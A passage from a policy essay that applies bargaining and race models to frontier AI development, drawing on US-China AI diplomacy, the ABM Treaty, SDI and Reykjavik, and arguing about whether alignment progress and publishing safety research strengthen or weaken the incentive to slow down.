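Slowing down could also save the companies money. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news outlet Semafor, argues that each new generation of models costs far more than the last, so investors would more easily see how a slower company could make a profit. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no direct cost of development, so its firms would slow down only if there were some danger. If development is expensive enough, two real firms could gain by slowing down together even if AI were perfectly safe, so their willingness to slow down is weak evidence that they fear a catastrophe. Critics of a slowdown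 can also have their own interests. Jensen Huang, who disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, runs Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies.

The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that the companies are capturing their regulators. He argues that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and in private, while the debate over AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. His argument is reasonable, but not all the lobbying has been public. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked, and one of the company's main lobbyists promised to revise it.

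Exempting smaller companies might help. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, two state laws discussed in Lawfare, have provisions that apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Startups dispute that these exemptions spare them the burden of compliance. Amodei says his proposed rules should cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves it to regulators to decide where the frontier begins.

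A slowdown can let weaker companies catch up with the leader. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, and only the leader waits. A law that stopped companies from going beyond a certain level of capability without proper safeguards would have a similar effect, because weaker companies could still reach that level. Amodei prefers this approach over a limit on the computing power that companies use to improve their models. A uniform limit of that kind could preserve the leader's advantage. But a small company might not be able to afford the safeguards.

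### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves.

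Beijing was also suspicious. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Amodei had given it some grounds, because although he wants international coordination, he also supports restricting China's access to advanced chips so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake the United States.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. In their model, though, a leader that slows down lets its rival catch up. Amodei wants the United States to slow down but keep its lead. This would be easier for Washington to accept, but it gives China little reason to slow down in return. China would gain some safety from American restraint even if it promised nothing.

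After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

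Like the hotline that followed the Cuban missile crisis, the channel could make both countries safer without requiring either to give up an advantage, but it would be harder to set up. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the current relationship allows. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

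The next exchange was due by November. That month the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes a speech in which he said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that they planned to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump was due to meet Xi for the third time that year. Bessent also warned against illusions about their differences. The plans he described would help each side understand the danger but wouldn't limit how fast either could develop AI.

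An agreement to slow down would not settle how to divide the future. In the earlier race between powers A and B with a 50% chance of losing everything, the Nash solution gave them 60 and 40. If they instead agreed only to slow down enough to remove the danger, and kept competing at the same odds, they could expect 70 and 30. The leader therefore has reason to settle the pace first and leave the division for later, while the trailing side should try to negotiate both at once.

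## Missile defence and the value of staying vulnerable

A shared danger stops giving both sides a reason to settle once either side can escape it. A nuclear power could try to escape by building a system to shoot down incoming missiles. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to forgo almost all such defences, deliberately leaving most of their cities open to attack.

### Why a shield can look like a threat

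Suppose country B has 1,000 nuclear warheads and country A has a shield that can stop 150. If B launches them all, 850 get through, so the shield does little for A. But if A strikes first and destroys 85% of B's warheads, B has only 150 left, and the shield can stop them all. The shield is most useful to a country that attacks first. B might therefore decide in a crisis that it has to fire before it loses its weapons. A system like Perimeter wouldn't solve B's problem, because it can launch the surviving missiles but can't get them past a shield.

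Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* quotes a 1983 American intelligence estimate that the Soviets probably had little confidence that their defences could stop a full American attack, but would value them against a weakened American retaliation.

A shield can also change a bargain when nobody plans to attack. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and each would get 10 if they failed to agree. A side with a shield would get 40 instead.

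| Who has a shield | No-agreement payoffs (A/B) | Surplus | Nash split (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10/10 | 80 | 50/50 |
| Only A | 40/10 | 50 | 65/35 |
| Both | 40/40 | 20 | 50/50 |

A's shield leaves B as exposed as before, but B still loses 15 units because A has less to fear from a breakdown and so has more leverage. If both have shields, the split is equal again, but the surplus is only a quarter of what it was because a breakdown would hurt both sides less, which gives them less reason to agree.

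Common protection can still be good for both countries. If talks fail 10% of the time, each can expect 46 units without shields and 49 with them, ignoring construction costs. The shields would leave the two countries worse off only if talks failed more than 40% of the time.

### McNamara's case against a shield

By 1966, the Soviet Union was building a missile defence system around Moscow, and the American military chiefs wanted their own, called Nike-X. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, argued against using Nike-X to protect cities from a large Soviet attack. He compared a light version, with extra protection for 25 cities, with a heavy version, with extra protection for 50. The table shows how many Americans he expected to die if the Soviet Union struck first in 1976.

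| American defence | Cost to build | Deaths if the Soviet Union does not respond to the shield | Deaths if it adds missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 million | – |
| Light | $9.9 billion | 15 million | 90 million |
| Heavy | $19.4 billion | 10 million | 75 million |

McNamara considered a Soviet response virtually certain. If the United States struck first, the heavy system would cut American deaths from 80 million to 5 million, so the Soviet Union would need more missiles to deter such a strike. McNamara noted that the United States was already improving its own missiles in response to the Soviet defences.

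The cost of cancelling out the shield depended on how many deaths the Soviets thought would deter an attack. If 22 million were enough, they would have to spend only 25 cents for every dollar the United States spent on defence. At 44 million the costs would be equal, and at 66 million the Soviets would have to spend about $1.67. The case against the shield was therefore strongest if a fairly small threat was enough to deter the United States.

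McNamara was more favourable to a small system against China. If China had no more than 25 missiles, such a system might prevent all American deaths from a Chinese attack. In September 1967, he announced that the United States would build one, and in the same speech warned of an "action-reaction phenomenon" with the Soviet Union (University of Toronto's *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release*). The United States was willing to seek one-sided protection from a rival that couldn't yet overcome it.

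### How Moscow came round

The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, found McNamara's argument repellent. According to the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967; ABMs are anti-ballistic missiles), he told British leaders in February 1967 that it amounted to "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He argued that if every country could perfect its defences, nuclear war would be "neutralized" and people could live in peace.

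In June, President Johnson brought McNamara to a meeting with Kosygin in Glassboro, New Jersey, where McNamara proposed limiting both offensive and defensive weapons. According to *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, Johnson repeatedly asked for a time and place for talks. Kosygin wanted to deal with the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East first, and said he was still shocked by McNamara's claim that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones.

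The Foreign Service Journal (2020) says the Soviet leaders were baffled, and suggests they had never heard a detailed account of how defence affects offence, because their military controlled nuclear strategy. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kosygin had told the British four months earlier that he fully understood that one side's defences encouraged the other to build more missiles. He seems to have disliked the conclusion more than he misunderstood the argument. In August, according to a record published by the National Security Archive, the Soviet ambassador hinted to an American official that his government was having a long debate about it.

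The United States also gave Moscow a more practical reason to negotiate. In 1969, the Senate approved the Safeguard missile defence system by one vote, which allowed President Nixon to offer to limit something the Soviets had reason to fear. This pressure and McNamara's argument both made a limit on defences more attractive, so it's hard to separate their effects.

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. Each country could defend two areas, its capital and one field of long-range missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they couldn't become the start of a national shield (FAS, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*). The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or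 on mobile land launchers (NTI). A 1974 protocol reduced the two permitted areas to one (Dawn, *The ABM Treaty*).

In bargaining terms, the two governments agreed to keep the no-agreement payoff low for both sides. Each gave up some protection in return for knowing that its own missiles could still get through. The treaty also spared both governments the expense of building shields and more missiles to overcome the other side's shield. It did not make a war less destructive if deterrence failed.

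### A shield in space

On 23 March 1983, President Reagan called for a defence that could destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was often called Star Wars because it included research on lasers and other weapons in space. Reagan wanted people to be safe without relying on the threat of retaliation.

The Soviet government accused Reagan of trying to take away its ability to retaliate. It considered SDI together with the accurate new American missiles, including some about to arrive in Europe that could hit Soviet targets at very short notice. Podvig reports that a Soviet commission of scientists and officials was more sceptical about the technology, and concluded that even prototype laser or particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

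The Soviet defence industry still asked for its own programme. In July 1985, the government approved two large collections of projects on missile defence and space weapons. Many of the projects were older ones that the industry could now present as a response to SDI.

### One word at Reykjavik

Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. The State Department's *Cold War* (1986), an American record of the final session, shows that they came close to an agreement. Both were willing to halve their long-range nuclear weapons within five years. Gorbachev proposed eliminating the rest over the next five, while Reagan's text covered only ballistic missiles. When Reagan said he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons, Gorbachev replied that they could do it.

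Both leaders also agreed not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years. But Gorbachev wanted to confine research and testing on space defences to the laboratory, and Reagan wouldn't accept the word "laboratory". He had promised Americans that he would not give up SDI, and said he would be badly hurt at home if he did. Gorbachev said he would look like a fool if he agreed to give up his missiles while the United States developed a shield.

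Reagan wanted a missile defence as insurance in case a madman built nuclear missiles after disarmament, and he asked why anyone would object to a defence against weapons that no longer existed. His argument overlooked the years it would take to disarm. In the earlier example, A's shield could stop only 150 of B's 1,000 warheads. If both countries cut their arsenals to 150, the same shield would stop every warhead B had, even without a first strike. Deep cuts therefore make a poor shield much more valuable, so Gorbachev had reason to insist on limits to SDI even if he doubted that it would ever stop a full attack.

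To address the problem of one-sided protection, Reagan had offered a treaty the previous day committing the United States to share the benefits of its defences, according to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). Gorbachev dismissed the offer, saying the United States wouldn't even share its milking machines. Savranskaya and Blanton (2006), in *The Reykjavik File*, wonder what would have happened if he had accepted. The American military would probably have resisted handing over its most advanced technology, and the Soviets would have had to disarm long before they knew whether the United States would keep its word. The Soviet negotiator Georgy Arbatov said the American plan would require "an exceptional level of trust".

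By 30 October, the Soviet leadership was discussing a concession that would allow tests in the air and at test sites on the ground, but not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton say that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's position. That seems a little overstated, since Reagan had refused to rule out testing in space. The Americans wouldn't discuss the proposal when the foreign ministers met in November, and the Iran-Contra scandal soon weakened Reagan.

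### Separating the issues

In February 1987, Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition for an agreement on intermediate-range missiles. On 8 December, he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty also gave each side the right to inspect the other's sites, which the ABM Treaty had not.

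These missiles were easier to deal with separately because the Soviet Union didn't depend on them to retaliate against American cities. Giving them up didn't make SDI more dangerous, and in return the United States removed the missiles in Europe that worried the Soviet Union most.

Supporters of SDI see the Soviet retreat as proof that the programme worked. On this view, the Soviet Union realised it couldn't afford a new technological race and had to make concessions. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, has long felt that the programme played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. SDI clearly mattered to Gorbachev, who at Reykjavik made limiting it a condition for enormous cuts to nuclear arsenals.

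But the United States refused that trade. Nixon had accepted limits on Safeguard in exchange for limits on Soviet defences. Reagan couldn't do the same with SDI because he wasn't willing to give it up. At Reykjavik, the Soviets offered more because of SDI, but his refusal prevented an agreement.

The Soviet documents that Podvig examined give little support to the idea that SDI forced Moscow's later concessions. They come mainly from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry. When arms talks resumed in 1985 after a Soviet walkout, Moscow's positions had hardly changed since 1983. Podvig concludes that SDI probably made it harder to restart the talks. In an earlier article, Podvig (2013) calls SDI "counterproductive as a bargaining chip".

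The Soviet Union also found cheaper ways to respond than building its own shield. Two days after Reykjavik, the leadership asked for faster work on countermeasures. Engineers proposed decoys, faster-burning engines, and missiles that spun so that a laser couldn't keep heating the same spot. One design would have given a missile eight separate second stages, so the defenders would have faced eight targets soon after launch. Most of the projects used proven technology.

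This limited SDI's leverage. In the earlier example, A's shield gained it 15 units. If B could cancel out the shield by giving up 3 units, it would end up with 47, so it would never concede more than 3 to get rid of the shield. Podvig argues that confidence in the countermeasures allowed Soviet leaders to stop making arms cuts conditional on limits to SDI. But the plans went to the Defence Council only in July 1987, five months after Gorbachev had separated the INF talks from SDI, so they can't fully explain his decision. He may have relied on his scientists' earlier advice that a shield would be easy to overcome, or simply wanted the American missiles out of Europe.

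The negotiations also restrained Soviet weapons. In May 1987, the Soviet Union launched Skif-DM, a test craft for a space laser, but only after cancelling the experiments that looked most like weapons tests. Podvig thinks the Reykjavik summit had probably made Soviet leaders worry that such tests would weaken their case against SDI. A software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit, and work on its successor stopped within months.

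The archives therefore suggest that SDI was more of an obstacle than a source of leverage. They are better evidence about Soviet weapons programmes than about Gorbachev's private fears, and they can't show whether he would have offered such deep cuts at Reykjavik if SDI had never existed.

### After the ABM Treaty

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it withdrew on 13 June 2002. A few days later, work began on a missile defence site in Alaska that the treaty had banned (Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*). Bush wanted protection against small attacks from countries such as North Korea.

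Russia responded by abandoning START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Yet only weeks earlier the two countries had signed another treaty to reduce their arsenals, and in 2010 they signed New START, which limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Agreement was still possible partly because the new American missile defence system was small. Its 44 interceptors in Alaska and California could do little against a full Russian attack.

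Russia still prepared for a larger shield. In 2018, President Putin unveiled several new weapons and presented them as a response to American missile defences. One was Avangard, a nuclear warhead that glides and manoeuvres on its way to the target. Soviet engineers had begun work on a similar weapon, Albatros, in 1987 to defeat SDI.

President Trump ordered a far more ambitious shield in January 2025. The programme, now called Golden Dome, is supposed to protect the United States from Russia and China as well as weaker states, partly with interceptors in space. In May 2025, Trump said it would cost $175 billion and take about three years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the space-based interceptors alone could cost as much as $542 billion over 20 years.

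Russia and China called the plan destabilising in a joint statement that month and objected that it ignored the link between offensive and defensive weapons, which is essentially the argument McNamara had made to Kosygin. China has more reason to worry because its arsenal is smaller. A shield that could stop 150 warheads would stop about a tenth of the 1,550 that New START allowed Russia, but a quarter of the 600 or so that the Pentagon estimated China had in 2024. China was already expanding its arsenal before Trump announced Golden Dome, but the programme gives it another reason to continue.

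Arms control has largely collapsed. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, but said Russia would watch American plans for interceptors in space. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, leaving no binding limit on the two largest nuclear arsenals.

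Putting interceptors in space costs less than it did in Reagan's time because rockets are cheaper, so Golden Dome might be harder to offset than SDI. If Russia and China can still offset it by building more missiles, the United States will have paid for a shield and ended up about as vulnerable as before. If they can't, the United States will gain leverage over them, but they will have a strong incentive to act before the shield is finished.

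## Progress on alignment and the incentive to settle

Unlike a missile shield, which protects only the country that owns it, alignment research could protect everyone, because a misaligned system would also threaten its owner's rivals. But if the research makes a race safer, each side can expect more from racing and has less reason to settle.

Whether the surplus shrinks depends on what the research does to the danger under an agreement. Suppose the future is worth 100. Let r be the risk of catastrophe in a race and s the risk that remains if the parties settle. Together they can expect 100(1 − r) from racing and 100(1 − s) from settling, so

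surplus = 100(r − s)

The table starts with r = 30% and s = 10%. It also shows what two powers would get under the Nash solution if A would win 70% of the races that don't end in catastrophe.

| What alignment research achieves | r | s | Surplus | Nash payoffs (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 30% | 10% | 20 | 59/31 |
| A method that halves both risks | 15% | 5% | 10 | 64.5/30.5 |
| A method that helps only racers | 12% | 10% | 2 | 62.6/27.4 |
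| A method that works only with time and care | 30% | 2% | 28 | 63/35 |

An alignment method might help only racers if it quickly caught mistakes that careful developers would have avoided anyway. A surplus of 2 units might not be enough for a deal, because if inspections lowered the two powers' combined payoff by 5 units, they would do better to race.

An alignment method might require a year of tests on each new model, which a power racing its rival would skip. Progress on methods that work only with time and care gives both powers more reason to settle.

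The leader gains in every row, but the trailing side doesn't. When a method halves both risks, the future is safer, but B's payoff falls from 31 to 30.5 because A has less to fear from a race. B therefore has a selfish reason to prefer slow methods.

### When progress does harm

A smaller surplus isn't bad in itself. If alignment research removed all danger from both racing and settling, the surplus in this example would be zero and nobody would have to fear a catastrophe. Progress does harm only if it prevents a settlement that the parties would otherwise have reached.

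Suppose a method cuts the risk of catastrophe from racing from 30% to 15% but leaves the risk under a settlement at 10%. A race is now worth 85 instead of 70, while a settlement is still worth 90. The parties lose 5 units if they would have settled but now race, and gain 15 if they would have raced anyway.

Let q be the chance that the parties would have settled without the method. Without it, the future is worth 70 + 20q on average. If the method rules out a settlement, the future is worth 85, so the method does harm only if q is above 75%. If it leaves a 40% chance of a settlement, the future is worth 87 on average, and the method does harm only if q is above 85%.

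A small improvement could do harm more easily. If a method raised the value of a race only from 70 to 73 but ended any chance of a settlement, it would do harm whenever q was above 15%. But an improvement that small would rarely end the chance of a settlement, because it would leave a surplus of 17.

### Spending safety on speed

In these examples, the technology alone determines the risk of a race, but developers also choose how much risk to take. Economists call it risk compensation when people respond to a safer technology by using it more dangerously. For example, a 1975 study by Sam Peltzman found that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

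*Notes on risk compensation* suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable AI systems by making systems more reliable. This training method uses people's ratings to improve a system's behaviour.

The essay models a single AI lab that chooses how capable to make its system. If C is the system's capability and S is the amount of safety work others have done, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S). The lab's payoff is C + k if it avoids catastrophe and 0 otherwise, where k measures how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The lab's best choice of C is S − k, or zero if that is negative. The table uses k = 1.

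| Safety work (S) | Capability the lab chooses (C) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Lab's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.9 |
| 20 | 19 | 39% | 7.7 |

More safety work makes a catastrophe more likely here, even though the lab acts rationally and gains from each increase. This extreme result depends on the survival formula and on the lab always being able to build something more capable. If the lab couldn't go beyond a capability of 3, any safety work above 4 units would reduce the danger, and 12 units would give a 78% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

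Competition gives developers another reason to trade safety for speed. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers as dividing their spending between safety, which lowers the chance of disaster, and performance, which helps them beat their rivals. Trager and several colleagues have studied this tradeoff in a series of papers.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains how an alignment breakthrough could leave the world no safer. Suppose researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and share it with every company and government. Developers could keep their systems' capabilities the same and enjoy the extra safety, but competition pushes them to build more capable systems at the level of risk they already accept.

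Safety improvements help most reliably when developers are already going as fast as they can, a limit Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary. Reckless companies may already be at this limit, in which case they can't trade extra safety for more speed. More cautious companies can, and only a large improvement is sure to make them safer. Safety improvements can increase total risk in the model, but the group considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires quite restrictive assumptions.

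### A safer weapon and a more dangerous race

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found the same effect in a race between two states. The leader can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait until it knows more. The trailing state can only wait or deploy a crude version as risky as the leader's most powerful one. A state that learns enough can eventually deploy the technology safely.

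In one of the paper's examples, losing to the rival is 30% as bad as a disaster, and deploying the weaker version carries a 5% risk. The table shows what happens as the riskier versions become safer. The last column gives the chance that the race ends in disaster, calculated from the paper's assumptions.

| Risk each time a state deploys a riskier version | What the states do | Chance of disaster over the whole race |
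|---|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Both wait, and deploy the weaker version if the trailing state catches up | 4% |
| About 17% to 20% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the trailing state waits, but both deploy the most powerful version if they draw level | 9% to 10% |
| Just below 17% | Both deploy the most powerful version they have | 18% |
| 5% | The same | 5% |

A safety advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race about four times as dangerous. Even a cut to 5% would leave it slightly more dangerous than before.

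The jumps are sharp partly because the model is simple, with states having only three levels of knowledge and knowing all the risks exactly. Stafford and colleagues also consider only the safest equilibrium when there are several. The general point is still plausible, because a government may refuse to use a weapon it considers too dangerous, then change its mind once the weapon is somewhat safer.

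Safety advances are less likely to backfire between bitter enemies, who are more willing to deploy dangerous technology even without them. In this model, reducing enmity never makes the race more dangerous, but it means a safety advance has to be larger before it is sure to help.

People may also respond to things other than the size of the danger, such as their position in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory race in which unsafe moves earned players more money and faster progress, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. If position matters more than the level of risk, safer technology may cause less risk compensation than the models predict. But the setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so this is weak evidence about a shared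 catastrophe.

### Why faster safety work can favour slowing down

Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model of two AI firms, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain and lets firms that pace grow faster.

In the earlier example, profits grow by 2% a year in a race, firms discount future profits by 5% a year, and the hazard is 2% a year. Racing forever is worth 20 times a firm's current annual profit. Pacing is worth 25 times that profit if safety work advances at half the firms' top speed, and 29.4 times if it advances at 80%. Faster safety work therefore nearly doubles the gain from pacing rather than racing, from 5 to 9.4 times current annual profit.

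Suppose instead that research halves the hazard to 1% and safety work still advances at half the top speed. Racing is then worth 25, the same as pacing. If the hazard falls any further, racing is the only equilibrium. The model can therefore support either conclusion, depending on whether progress lets careful firms move faster or makes careless ones safer.

The firms also have a fixed top speed, so a firm that is already racing can't use safety progress to go faster, whereas the states that Stafford and colleagues describe can switch to a more powerful version. But Fudenberg and Koh show that if the danger rises gradually as a system gets further ahead of safety work, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety work advances at almost the firms' top speed.

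*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives another reason why safety research can make delay more valuable. In its model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at each later level of capability by about 64%, so it helps to finish more of that research before the most dangerous systems arrive.

The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

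If every racing lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. If the future is worth 100, this would raise the value of racing from 25 to about 46. Labs would then gain about 50 by agreeing to slow down, compared with 71 before, even if the extra safety work did nothing for them once they had agreed. The safety work weakens the case for an agreement but leaves it very strong.

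These figures illustrate the model and aren't a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that safety research is equally productive at every level of capability, which may be wrong.

*Against racing to AGI* discusses the opposite view, that alignment research needs more capable systems to make progress. Findings from weaker systems may not apply to stronger ones, and some researchers hope to use advanced AI to do alignment research. If this view is right, a long pause would do less to reduce s, and the surplus from an agreement would be smaller.

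Researchers may need more capable systems to study, which is a good argument for continuing to develop AI but a weaker one for racing. They also need time to study each system before the next one arrives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that a race would probably divert time and resources from safety research and encourage secrecy.

### How safe do people think AI is?

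The surplus that governments and companies see depends on their own estimates of r and s. Papers from 2026 use very different figures.

| Source | Risk in a race | Risk under an agreement | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's main case, with a common rule on speed | 75% | 4% | 71 |
| Gan's main case, with a government cap on each company's risk | 75% | 40% | 35 |
| Gan's lower case, with a government cap | 25% | 10% | 15 |
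| Roussel and colleagues, if both states pause | 15% | 0 | 15 |

These figures are all estimates, not measurements. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction are often only around 5%, but that researchers give much higher figures when the question includes a permanent loss of control. Respondents to an earlier survey put the chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%.

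AI developers disagree too, as Amodei and Zuckerberg did over whether to slow down after the attack on Hugging Face. Both of their companies signed the White House accord, but in Gan's model the accord wouldn't slow the race, because it doesn't limit speed and each lab would still gain as much from going faster.

Disagreement about the risk also affects who gets the better deal. Suppose A believes a new method has cut the risk of catastrophe from racing to 12%, while B still puts it at 30%. Both think an agreement would leave a risk of 10%. With the same 70/30 odds, A expects 61.6 from racing and B expects 21. The Nash solution then gives A about 73% of the future's resources, compared with 66% if both put the risk from racing at 30%.

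A therefore has a reason to sound more confident about alignment than it is. This incentive is dangerous because the companies and governments that know most about their own systems may also gain the most by exaggerating how safe those systems are. If B made the same claim, the surplus would appear to be only 2, and the two powers might not sign a treaty that was actually worth 20 to them.

### Keeping the prize and keeping the treaty

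Reliable alignment would also make winning the race to superintelligence more valuable. A winning country may lose everything if it can't control its superintelligence, but if it can, it might keep all the gains, including the power to dominate its rivals.

Tan's model of two states shows how progress on alignment could speed up a race. In the earlier example, raising the chance of alignment from 50% to 90% lowers the prize at which the states start to race from 20 to about 11.

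Better alignment gives both states more reason to hurry, but it makes hurrying far less harmful and makes them much less likely to race at a loss. If each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe, deployment becomes worthwhile for the leader at a prize of about 22 instead of 120, and the "suicide region" shrinks from 100 units to 11.

Alignment could also make a treaty easier to enforce. Forethought's proposals for tamper-proof AI controllers, or a nightwatchman on every space probe, would work only if both sides could trust the AI systems to follow the agreed rules.

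Suppose that racing carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and a working treaty 10%, but the treaty has only a 50% chance of holding. If it fails, the race resumes as before. Signing is worth 80 out of 100 on average, which is 10 more than racing. Now suppose alignment research halves both risks and makes enforcement completely reliable. Signing is worth 95 and racing 85, so the surplus is still 10 because better enforcement offsets the effect of the smaller danger.

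How much AI enforcement helps depends on why the parties wanted a deal. Evenly matched powers with logarithmic utility would want a treaty even if racing were safe, so enforcement may be the main thing they lack. Powers with linear utility would not want a treaty if racing were safe, however well AI could enforce it.

It may also be easier for a country to align an AI system with its own aims than to prove to a rival what the system's aims are. If so, alignment research could make racing safe before it makes treaties trustworthy. Methods that let outsiders verify a system's aims would therefore be especially valuable.

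### Should researchers keep safety work to themselves?

If fear encourages agreement and safety research reduces fear, researchers might consider withholding some of their results. Stafford and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be better to wait to release results until they can make a dangerous weapon much safer. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have avoided partly because they fear terrible mistakes. A modest safety improvement might persuade governments to use these weapons while they were still very dangerous. Researchers could instead work on making a less powerful alternative safer.

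The argument that sharing safety research can be harmful depends on states already holding back. One reply to *Notes on risk compensation* objects that AI developers show little "meaningful restraint", so there is almost none for safety work to erode. The essay's author largely agrees about the present, but thinks this could change as AI becomes more capable and dangerous. The pauses of 2026 suggest that some restraint now exists, but preserving a few weeks' delay is a weak reason to hide a method that could prevent a catastrophe.

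The same reply argues that much safety research helps people agree on how dangerous AI is. Agreement matters because the developer who worries least is the most likely to press ahead, and withholding the research could leave that developer just as confident.

Withholding an alignment method is also a bad bet unless a settlement is very likely. Suppose publishing it would raise the value of a race from 70 to 85 but reduce the chance of a settlement from 40% to 20%. The future would be worth 78 on average if researchers kept the method secret and 86 if they published it. Researchers who kept it secret would also be exposing the public to more danger, without telling anyone, in the hope of frightening governments into cooperating.

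A more honest way to limit risk compensation is to correct exaggerated claims, which leaves people only as afraid as the evidence justifies. Another commenter on the essay points out that a project may do more harm than good if it reduces risk by much less than people think, so it is worth telling them how small the reduction is.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint safety research between rivals could advance dangerous capabilities, help one side more than the other, or expose secrets. To study how AI might attack a country's computer networks, for example, researchers may need detailed knowledge of those networks. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that collaboration between AI companies can also reduce hostility and give each company a stake in the others' safety.

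*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) found that states compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they learn that they are close. Openness makes the race safer overall unless a tiny lead is enough to win. This limits the earlier finding by Armstrong and colleagues, whose model always gives victory to the leading team, however small its lead.

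*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the same work, found that the race is more dangerous when the loser's system can cause a disaster as well as the winner's, partly because each side relies on the other's precautions. A summary, *Information in risky technology races*, suggests sharing safety knowledge with the leader in such cases, to discourage the leader from neglecting its own precautions. The summary also cautions against trusting any one model too much, including its own.

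A leader might instead offer knowledge in return for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) compare this to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and received help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. The treaty helped keep that number low, as did alliances and other factors.

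In the model, sharing technology can keep the trailing state out of the race when paying it would not. If the leader only paid its rival to stay out, it could stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch. Shared technology keeps the trailing state close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

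Alignment methods would be a poor thing to trade in this way, because the leader couldn't credibly threaten to withhold them. Suppose A offers B a method that would cut the risk of racing from 30% to 15%, but only if B stops racing. If B refuses, the race is worth 70 units if A withholds the method and 85 if A shares it. With a 70% chance of winning, A would gain 10.5 units by sharing it, as long as the method didn't help B to win. B could therefore refuse the deal and still expect to get the method. A would do better to offer something B wants but doesn't need for safety, such as AI for medicine or industry.
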